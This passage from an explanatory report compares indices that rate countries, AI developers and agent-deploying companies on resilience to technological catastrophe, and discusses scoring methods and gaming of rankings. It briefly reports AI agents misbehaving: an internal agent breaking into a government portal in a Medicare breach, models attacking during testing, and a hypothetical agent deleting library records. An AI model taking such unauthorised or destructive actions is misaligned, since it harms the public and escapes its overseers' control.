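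The assessment leaves out military AI, which the report acknowledges as an important source of risk. It also excludes some institutions that would be essential in an emergency, because it counts rules, legal duties and reporting channels only if they address AI explicitly. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws don't qualify, and presumably neither would the export law that the United States used against Anthropic in June. Yet general cybersecurity staff would probably have to deal with an AI agent that broke into a government portal, as they did in the Medicare breach. A government might improve its rating by adding the words "AI systems" to an old emergency plan, without hiring or training anyone.

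A "no" means only that the assessors found no evidence in the sources they searched. A government with a secret emergency plan gets the same answer as one with no plan. The 24 results are also not independent, because a single European Union regulation counts for France, Germany and Italy.

### The tiers for incident reporting

Six countries reached tier S or A for incident reporting. The rating depends on whether each country has:

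- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- rules that explicitly cover near misses
- formal arrangements for passing the information to other institutions or the public
- a published official record, since 2024, of receiving or handling a specific AI incident
- an official response to an incident in the country that appears in a public database.

Assessors begin with the requirements for tier S and work down until the country meets a set:

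| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A channel, a legal duty, arrangements for passing on information and a record of a specific incident, plus either coverage of near misses or a response to an incident in a database |
| A | A channel, a legal duty and a record of a specific incident |
| B | Any one of a channel, a legal duty or arrangements for passing on information; alternatively, both a record of an incident and a response to one in a database |
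| C | Either a record of an incident or a response to one in a database |
| D | None of these combinations |

These rules can penalise a country that has had no incidents. Suppose a small country opens a reporting office, requires companies to report incidents and near misses, and arranges for the office to alert other ministries. It meets four of the six conditions. If no incident has occurred, it gets a B, the same as a country that has only an online form. Then an AI agent deletes some records at a public library, the company reports it, and the office publishes a short notice. The country rises from B to S, although its laws and staff have not changed.

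An AI-assisted attack on a business would count towards a country's vulnerability in the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. The same attack could improve the country's rating in the World Internet Conference's assessment, provided that officials published a record of how they handled it.

The World Internet Conference has good reason to ask about real incidents. It distinguishes adopting a rule from carrying it out, and without this requirement a government could reach the top tier with an office that had never opened an incident report. The requirement may rarely penalize a country that had no incidents to record, because most of the 24 countries use AI widely, and one that has recorded none since 2024 has more likely missed them than avoided them. It would be less fair if later editions added many small countries.

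The same problem is worse for indicators of rarer events. To reach tier A for controls on deployment, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country would not qualify if its regulator only ever needed phone calls to persuade companies to fix their products, however strong the regulator's powers.

The World Internet Conference already uses a partial solution for emergency response by letting a country meet the practical experience requirement with either a real incident or an exercise. Assessors could treat incident reporting the same way by accepting a test report that the office received and passed on correctly. They could also label a complete but unused system "untested" to distinguish it from an online form.

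The rules give little weight to near misses. A country can reach tier A without covering them, and even tier S if officials have responded to an incident in a database. The figure of six therefore does not measure how many countries would hear about an event that nearly caused a catastrophe.

### Grading the companies that build AI

A country's laws may be a poor guide to how its companies behave. The EU's AI Act counts in France's favour in the World Internet Conference's assessment, but the French company Mistral came last of nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Act may still change Mistral's practices. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

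The index uses 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in the domains they knew best. The institute converted the letters to numbers, on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0, and averaged them. These are the overall results and three of the six domains:

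| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
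| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Reporting the scores to two decimal places implies more precision than the method can provide. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a margin of error or tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed. The difference between Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's scores is not meaningful, and even the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's could depend on one or two reviewers.

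The Future of Life Institute also credits companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in October 2025, which opposes developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Endorsing the statement may be sensible, but it shows a company's policy views more than its safeguards.

The existential safety grades are the most relevant to catastrophe. They cover a company's strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its support for safety research. No company scored above a D+. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to overrule its safety advisory group, and reported that it was unclear who at Google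 DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

The domain for current harms combines measures of hazard and coping capacity in one grade. Four of its nine indicators are sets of tests of model behavior, such as whether models refuse harmful requests. Others cover safeguards, military use, and the company's record of serious incidents and its response to them. A model that readily helps an attacker is a hazard, whereas a good response to an incident shows coping capacity.

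A company may also have more incidents than an equally careful rival because it has more users. Reviewers were free to account for this, but outsiders cannot see whether they did.

Events soon after the index's evidence cutoff provide a rough check on its grades. OpenAI had led the risk assessment domain, largely because it tested its models for a wide range of dangers and worked with outside testers. The Medicare breach followed on 19 June, and in July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed attacks their models had made during testing. These incidents do not prove that the ranking was wrong, because a C+ did not guarantee safety and the lowest-graded companies may have had incidents that they missed or did not disclose.

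The index's written advice has proved sounder than its grades. The index had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use began, and the agent in the Medicare breach was an internal one.

The company index and the World Internet Conference's country assessment are not fully independent, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that either is right. Zeng Yi helped lead the country assessment and was one of the index's seven reviewers. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, supplied the indicators for the index's grades on safety frameworks, and two of its staff contributed to the country assessment.

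### Companies that deploy AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents can affect society's resilience even if they don't build their own advanced models. Simons and colleagues adapted the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* into 16 indicators for these companies. Four cover how a company makes society more vulnerable, for example by giving agents more freedom to act without approval. Another four cover coping capacity, including ways to halt an agent, record its actions and repair the damage it causes. The other eight cover adaptive capacity, such as testing by outsiders and tools that help customers control their agents.

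For their trial on Microsoft, Simons and colleagues searched 21 of the company's public documents for 306 terms, read the matching passages, and kept the 142 relevant to an indicator. The documents had strong coverage of verifiable identities for agents, tests of what agents can do, and sales of AI tools for cyber defence. They contained little or no evidence of commitments to shut agents down in an emergency or compensate people harmed by agents. Simons and colleagues observe that coverage was best where safety helped the company sell its products.

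An automated count of relevant passages would have misleadingly shown strong coverage of two topics. Fifteen passages were counted under repairing errors, one of the highest totals, but Microsoft mostly used "remediation" in its technical sense of fixing a security problem. Twenty-five passages dealt with risk thresholds, but the policy did not forbid the company from deploying a model in the most dangerous category. Such a model would instead receive further review and safeguards.

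The vulnerability category again combines different parts of risk. The number of organisations using a company's agents is a measure of exposure, because it determines how many a failure would reach. An agent's freedom to act is closer to hazard, since it affects how likely a failure is and how much damage the agent can do before anyone intervenes. Dependence on the agents is a true vulnerability. Reporting the three separately would help assessors distinguish a company that sells tightly controlled agents widely from one that provides highly autonomous agents to a few customers.

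Simons and colleagues present the results as a profile of what Microsoft discloses, not a score. Microsoft might have commitments in internal documents that it has not published, and its published commitments might not affect what its engineers do. Simons and colleagues also have not tested whether a second reader would assign the same passages to the same indicators. The trial is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask Microsoft than for estimating how much the company strengthens or weakens society's resilience.

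### Readiness to adopt AI

The country indices with the widest coverage mostly measure whether a country can develop AI, use it in government or benefit from it economically, rather than its resilience to AI risks. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) reports that the Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 188 countries and that the AI Preparedness Index, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers 174.

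The IMF's index covers digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports the index's 2023 scores as 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China, and notes that they measure preparedness to adopt AI.

Suppose each of the four areas had equal weight. A country with 0.9 for digital infrastructure, 0.8 for skills, 0.8 for innovation and 0.3 for regulation would score 0.7, as would a country with 0.7 in every area. The first country would probably use more AI under weaker rules, but the overall score would not show this. Even a high regulation score might reflect good laws on privacy or online business that would help little after the release of an engineered virus.

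Success in adopting AI can make a catastrophe worse. A government that connected its hospitals, tax offices and power grid to AI agents would have adopted AI very successfully. But if all the agents came from one supplier, a single flaw could disrupt all these services at once. Paper records, spare equipment and staff who could work without the agents would limit the damage. But these wouldn't count toward a measure of digital infrastructure, and an assessor of adoption might even see them as signs that the government was behind.

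These indices have some relevance, because fast networks and skilled officials help in many emergencies. But as with general state capacity, a low score is more informative than a high one.

Some of the newer indices measure more than adoption. The 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index has 69 indicators in six groups, one of them called resilience. A government could still score well overall because of the other five, which include AI infrastructure and the use of AI in the public sector. The OECD (2026) designed its index to measure national AI capabilities and progress in carrying out its Recommendation on AI, a set of principles for governments. One of those principles concerns safety and security, but progress towards it does not mean that a country has a tested emergency service.

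The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) concentrates on governance. It weights five dimensions equally and uses 17 indicators of government policy, five of the work of civil society organisations and 15 of the conditions that support responsible AI. It then subtracts a penalty for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. The final score therefore mixes the danger in a country with the quality of its institutions, but the index assesses the penalty separately, so an analyst who had both the score and the penalty could add the penalty back.

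| Assessment | Who or what it assesses | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* | Countries; tried on Australia | Vulnerability, coping and adaptive capacity for cyber, chemical and biological attacks | Loss of control over AI; any standard for "enough" |
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries | AI laws, regulators, testing, incident reporting and international cooperation | Military AI; laws and channels that do not mention AI; unpublished arrangements |
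| Future of Life Institute | Nine AI developers | Testing, safety plans, internal governance, disclosure and current harms | Society's ability to respond; security measures that protect models from theft |
| Simons and colleagues | Companies that deploy AI agents; tried on Microsoft | Published information on agents' reach, autonomy, oversight and repair | Whether the company does what it has published |
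| *Global Index on Responsible AI* | Countries | Government policy, civil society and supporting conditions | Undocumented initiatives; performance in a catastrophe |
| OECD index | Countries | National AI capabilities and progress on the OECD's principles | Performance in a catastrophe |
| Oxford Insights index | 188 countries | Government policy, infrastructure and use of AI, with one group of indicators on resilience | Performance in a catastrophe |
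| IMF index | 174 countries | Digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation | Emergency response; the added exposure that comes with adoption |

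## Can the indicators be combined into one score?

Some of these assessments produce a single number, such as the GHS Index's score out of 100, while the World Internet Conference gave separate tiers for each indicator. Calculating an overall score is easy, but it is much harder to choose a formula that matches how the capacities work together in a crisis, and to keep the score accurate once governments want a higher one.

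Statisticians disagree about whether to combine indicators. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quotes a summary of the dispute by the Canadian economist Andrew Sharpe. Supporters of a composite index, a single score calculated from several indicators, think that it can capture something real and that it attracts attention from the press and therefore from politicians. Opponents would publish a good set of indicators without combining them, mainly because they consider the weights arbitrary.

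### Building an index

The handbook sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. The choices that most affect a country's score are which indicators to include and how to put them on a common scale, weight them and average them.

The builders of an index should choose indicators that follow from an explanation of what it measures. They then have to deal with missing data by either dropping a country or estimating the missing value. Two statisticians quoted in the handbook call estimating "both seductive and dangerous". Missing data will be common in any index of AI resilience, because governments keep many test results secret. If the builders gave a secretive government the average result for similar countries, they would be crediting it with a capacity that nobody had observed.

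Indicators in hours, dollars and percentages need a common scale before anyone can average them. Suppose four countries take 2, 10, 20 and 200 hours to detect the same simulated cyberattack. Three common methods give these results:

| Hours to detect the attack | Position between slowest (0) and fastest (100) | Score by rank | Meets a 12-hour target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| 10 | 96 | 67 | Yes |
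| 20 | 91 | 33 | No |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | No |

The country that takes 20 hours scores 91 by the first method and 33 by the second, and it misses the target. The first method makes the three faster countries look nearly equal because one country is extremely slow. A target is usually best for measuring resilience, provided it comes from a common scenario. If an attacker would need 12 hours to reach the controls of a power grid, detection after 20 hours is too late, even if many other countries are slower. Such a target also provides the standard of "enough" that the Australian trial of the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* lacked.

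Most indices weight their indicators equally, so subjects with more indicators count for more. An index with ten indicators on laws and two on exercises would give laws five sixths of the total weight. Two indicators that measure almost the same thing count it twice. Weights can also come from statistical methods or from experts who divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, but the OECD considers weights to be value judgments whichever method produces them.

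### Three averages, two winners

Suppose two countries have scores from 0 to 10 for detecting an outbreak, deciding what to do and containing it. Country A scores 9, 9 and 1, and country B scores 6 for all three.

| Rule | Country A (9, 9, 1) | Country B (6, 6, 6) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by three | 6.3 | 6 | A |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the cube root | 4.3 | 6 | B |
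| Minimum: take the lowest score | 1 | 6 | B |

The arithmetic mean fits capacities that can replace one another. A country can get masks from its own factories, from imports or from a stockpile, so a large stockpile can make up for a lack of factories. (If the three sources are measured in masks, it is simpler to add them up.)

Detection, decision and containment cannot replace one another in this way, because each step depends on the one before it. Country A would quickly notice the outbreak and decide what to do, but then fail to contain it. The minimum works best when the weakest step limits the whole response, as when a laboratory can process only 100 samples a day however many the clinics send. If each step instead has its own chance of failing, the assessor should multiply the chances of success, as for the steps of a verification regime. If the scores are treated as probabilities,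 A's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, and B's is about 22 per cent. INFORM combines its three dimensions using the geometric mean, which ranks countries in the same order as this product.

The choice of rule also affects which scores a government has reason to improve. Under the arithmetic mean, A gains a third of a point by raising any score by one. Under the geometric mean, it gains 1.1 points by raising containment from 1 to 2, but less than 0.2 by raising detection from 9 to 10. The OECD notes that the geometric mean gives countries this incentive to work on weak areas, and that countries with low scores will prefer the arithmetic mean.

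Both stricter rules have drawbacks. The minimum gives 9, 9, 1 the same score as 1, 1, 1, so a country gets no credit for improving anything except its weakest capacity. The geometric mean is very sensitive to errors in low scores. If A's containment score could be wrong by one point either way, its geometric mean could be anywhere from 0 to 5.5, while its arithmetic mean would stay between 6 and 6.7.

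Scoring a real institution usually requires a mixture of rules. Hospitals and sewage testing can partly replace each other in detecting an outbreak, so an assessor could average their scores or take the higher one to get a score for detection. The assessor could then use the minimum or the geometric mean to combine that score with the scores for decision and containment.

Builders can find out how much these choices matter by recalculating the index with many different methods and weights. Under the arithmetic mean, A comes first unless containment has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, not far above its equal share of 33.3 per cent. If every possible division of the weights were equally likely, A would come first about 61 per cent of the time. Under the geometric mean, B comes first unless containment has less than about 18 per cent of the weight. The publisher should therefore report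 that the order of the two countries depends on the method. But even a ranking that stays the same in every such test can be meaningless if the index has the wrong indicators, and the OECD regards getting the theory right as the main challenge.

### From countries to the world

Averaging all countries' scores to measure the world's resilience raises the same problem. Many of the protections are global public goods, which benefit every country, whether or not it helped to pay, and one country's benefit does not reduce another's. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett classified such goods by whose effort determines the supply. Some depend on the combined efforts of all countries, some on the best single effort, and some on the country that does least.

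Slowing climate change depends on the sum of countries' efforts, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Deflecting an asteroid needs only one capable country. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of the book of the same name, points out that weakest-link goods give every country a reason to help failing states become stable.

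Protection against technological catastrophes involves all three kinds:

| Task | What it mainly depends on | Most informative score for the world |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous pathogens inside laboratories | Weakest link | The lowest among countries that have such laboratories |
| Developing a vaccine | Best single effort | The highest of any country |
| Manufacturing enough doses | Sum of efforts | Total capacity |
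| Finding ways to make AI safer | Best single effort | The highest of any country |
| Restraint in developing dangerous AI | Weakest link, if one violation is enough for a catastrophe | The lowest among countries able to build it |

Suppose 20 countries have high-risk laboratories. Nineteen each have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a serious leak over ten years, and the last has an 80 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak somewhere is about 34 per cent. Halving the risk in all 19 safer countries would lower it to 27 per cent, while raising the last country's chance of avoiding a leak to 99 per cent would lower it to 18 per cent. The average chance of avoiding a leak is 98 per cent, and a reader who saw only that figure could hardly tell how high the combined risk is or how much of it comes from one country.

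Containing an outbreak after a pathogen has escaped is harder to classify. In Barrett's table of examples, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, suppressing an outbreak at its source is a best-effort good, presumably because one well-equipped country can send help. That classification is reasonable once other countries know about the outbreak. Until then, everyone depends on the country where it began, whose surveillance could be the weakest in the world.

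Vaccine development is a clearer case, because one successful design can serve everyone. The world would be much better placed if one country scored 10 for vaccine research and all the others scored 0 than if every country scored 3, even though the average would be far lower. But a design protects people only after they receive doses, so a high score for the best laboratory should not hide a low one for manufacturing or distribution.

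Barrett classed agreements not to do something, such as bans on nuclear tests, separately as mutual restraint. AI Impacts applied this category to governments that might race to build superhuman AI or try to keep its benefits for themselves, and classed technical research on AI safety as a best-effort good. Restraint behaves like a weakest-link good if a single reckless project could cause a catastrophe. If the danger instead grows with the number of projects, restraint by most countries still helps, and the sum of efforts is a better measure. Safety research also has a weak link, because a discovery doesn't make a model safer if the model's developer ignores it.

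Countries may not agree that restraint is beneficial. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on some uses of genetic engineering as public goods, since the concept of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone recognises as beneficial. A government that expects to win the race to advanced AI might not see restraint that way. Even governments that do may leave the work to others, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A great power might find it worthwhile to set and enforce safety standards alone, but its rivals could respond by developing AI faster.

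### How the United Nations scores preparedness

Country scores also leave out international bodies. The best-known attempt to score those is a survey for the Global Risk Report, in which the United Nations (2024) used answers from 1,111 people in governments, companies, civil society, universities and the UN itself. Each respondent rated multilateral institutions on five risks, chosen at random from 28. The ratings, from 1 to 7, covered how well the institutions could identify the risk before it became a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and mitigate the damage and ensure a timely recovery. The preparedness score is the arithmetic mean of the three:

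| Risk | Identification | Reduction | Mitigation | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in cybersecurity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| New pandemic | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Biological risks | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Average of all 28 risks | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

These scores reflect people's opinions of institutions rather than tests of them, and the differences between the scores are small. Each person rated five risks, so only about 200 people rated each one. If their answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, each score would have a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so the survey could not show that institutions were better prepared for a pandemic than for AI. The UN printed the scores without error ranges.

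The average also mixes hazard with resilience, because it counts reducing the likelihood of a risk alongside mitigation and recovery. Identification is the highest of the three scores for most risks, so it raises the overall figure. The AI category's broad definition mentions inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, so a respondent may have been thinking of biased hiring software and had no view about a catastrophe.

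For the 2026 edition, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries. They again considered institutions better at detecting risks than at reducing them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), and 86 per cent said that funding for prevention and risk reduction was inadequate. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th of the 28 risks for preparedness, and cybersecurity breakdown 26th. In 2024, AI had tied with two other risks for 21st place. This fall of three places is little evidence that institutions got worse, because scores in that part of the table are close together and a risk's rank can fall even when its score rises.

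In 2024 the UN also identified "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. Importance combines a risk's likelihood and severity, so a risk can join or leave the list because respondents' perceptions have changed. By 2026 the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics had fallen more than that of any other risk. Under the 2024 method, such a fall could remove them from the list even if no institution had become better prepared.

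### What governments do to raise their scores

The best evidence of how governments respond to a ranking comes from the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, which eventually covered 190 economies. They scored how easy a country's rules made it to start and run a company, for example by counting the procedures and days needed to register one.

Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in a 2019 study that governments reformed the rules the index measured, and that many set up special units to improve their ranking. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a goal of reaching the top 50. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, whose data for India came only from Delhi and Mumbai.

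A better score did not necessarily make things easier for companies. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the official times in *Doing Business* with what firms reported in the Bank's own surveys. The two matched poorly, and firms in the same country reported very different waits for the same permit. The index measured the rules, but many firms got permits through private deals with officials. As with the copied institutions discussed earlier, a government could change the part assessors saw and leave the rest alone.

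Changes in method also changed countries' ranks. Chile's rank varied between 25th and 57th over about a decade, generally falling under its left-wing president and rising under her conservative rival. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the scores with a consistent method, and most of the movement disappeared. An outside review found no deliberate manipulation, but politicians had used the rankings in their campaigns as if they measured the presidents' policies.

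In September 2021, a law firm hired by the Bank reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition after pressure from senior leaders, who were then seeking China's support for an increase in the Bank's capital. The edition ranked China 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes, rejected the findings about her role. The Bank ended the series on the day the report was released.

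Self-reported figures can also be too high, especially when money depends on them. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, once paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 2008, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared these reports with household surveys. Governments had reported about 13.9 million additional children, but the surveys suggested about 7.4 million. Some of the gap may reflect poor record-keeping, but honest mistakes should not all favour the government. In 2018, Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz similarly found that countries generally scored their own health security higher than outside evaluators did.

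Performance indicators are harder to fake than laws, but people can still manipulate them. English ambulance services once had a target of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report that a suspicious number of recorded times fell just below eight minutes, and that inspectors found about a third of the services had "corrected" some of their times. A deadline for reporting AI incidents could have the same effect if companies choose when to record an incident as discovered.

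Assessors also introduce bias by rewarding what is easy to document. The OECD warns that giving more weight to reliable, widely available data can favour the indicators that are easiest to collect. An index that leaves out live tests for lack of data, or gives them no more weight than laws, encourages governments to write laws rather than run tests.

These incentives would be strong if developers used a ranking of AI resilience to decide which safeguards a country needed, a use that the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* suggests. A government that wanted early access to a powerful model would then gain from looking more resilient than it was.

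### The case for ranking countries anyway

Defenders of rankings argue that gaps don't get funded if nobody notices them. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* makes this point about the UN survey, noting that issues that attract less attention often lose funding. Biological risks may now be among those issues.

Germany provides good evidence that a poor ranking can lead to more spending. In December 2001 the OECD published the first results of PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds, and Germany scored below average. The public was so shocked that the federal government committed €4 billion to expanding all-day schools. Germany's average reading score rose from 484 in 2000 to 508 in 2012, but fell to 480 by 2022, after the pandemic closed schools. Many other things changed in those years, so the ranking's effect on attention and spending is much clearer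 than its effect on reading.

Kelley and Simmons also studied the US State Department's annual grades for countries' efforts against human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime after the department began monitoring them or gave them a poor grade. This finding shows that rankings can change laws, which critics of rankings do not dispute, but it does not cover how many traffickers went to prison.

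Scores already influence funding in health security. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded its first $338 million in grants in 2023 and tracks results with WHO's external evaluations and countries' self-reports. A country with a documented weakness in its laboratories can therefore make a stronger case for help, but it also has a reason to report a low score when it applies and a higher one when the grant ends.

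The German case suggests that a ranking does less harm when it is based on a direct test. A government could not raise its PISA score just by passing a law, because the score depended on how well pupils answered the questions. *Doing Business* gave points for rules, and governments adopted rules to earn them. A resilience index would attract attention whether it scored rules or test results, but governments would have more reason to improve their actual response if most of the points came from exercises and blind tests.

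### Keeping a score honest

The simplest safeguard is to publish every indicator alongside the overall score, with the weights and the formula. A reader could then see that country A had a 1 for containment and could recalculate the result with another formula. The OECD recommends breaking down a composite score like this to find what drives it. The World Bank went further when it replaced *Doing Business* with *Business Ready*, which scores regulations, public services and efficiency in practice separately.

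An index could discourage people from treating tiny differences as real by giving each country a range of plausible ranks, based on both the uncertainty in the data and the different methods the builders tried. "Between 12th and 31st" is harder to publicize than "19th", but more accurate. Where the ranges overlap heavily, it is enough to sort countries into broad groups.

Rotating the items makes it harder to prepare only for the test. Assessors could publish a pool of 40 exercises and choose five without notice each year. A government that had prepared for only ten could expect to be ready for about one in four of those chosen. But results from different exercises are hard to compare over time. PISA handles a similar problem by reusing some secret questions, and a resilience index could repeat a few confidential exercises every year.

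Audits work best if assessors choose the countries at random rather than relying on volunteers, as WHO's external evaluations do. Suppose auditors visited 20 randomly chosen countries and found that self-reported scores were 12 points too high on average. They could correct those 20 scores and warn readers of a similar bias in the rest. The auditors would need protection from the governments they scored and from their own managers, which the staff of *Doing Business* did not have.

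Expiry dates matter most where the technology changes quickly. For example, earlier passes in DNA screening tests became much weaker evidence once AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences. Each result should therefore carry the date of the test, the version of the technology and a date after which it no longer counts. The right period depends on the indicator:

| Indicator | Possible expiry | Event that should end it sooner |
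|---|---|---|
| A law gives a regulator emergency powers | 3 years | A court ruling or an amendment |
| A health ministry can staff an emergency centre | 1 year | Large budget cuts |
| DNA suppliers refuse dangerous test orders | 1 year | A new method of disguising sequences |
| An AI institute finds a dangerous skill hidden in a test model | 6 months | A much more capable generation of models |

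An expired result should count as unknown. Keeping the old score would give a government credit for a test that no longer means much, while changing it to zero would treat a lack of recent evidence as proof of failure. If too many results have expired, the publisher should withdraw the overall score until assessors repeat the tests.
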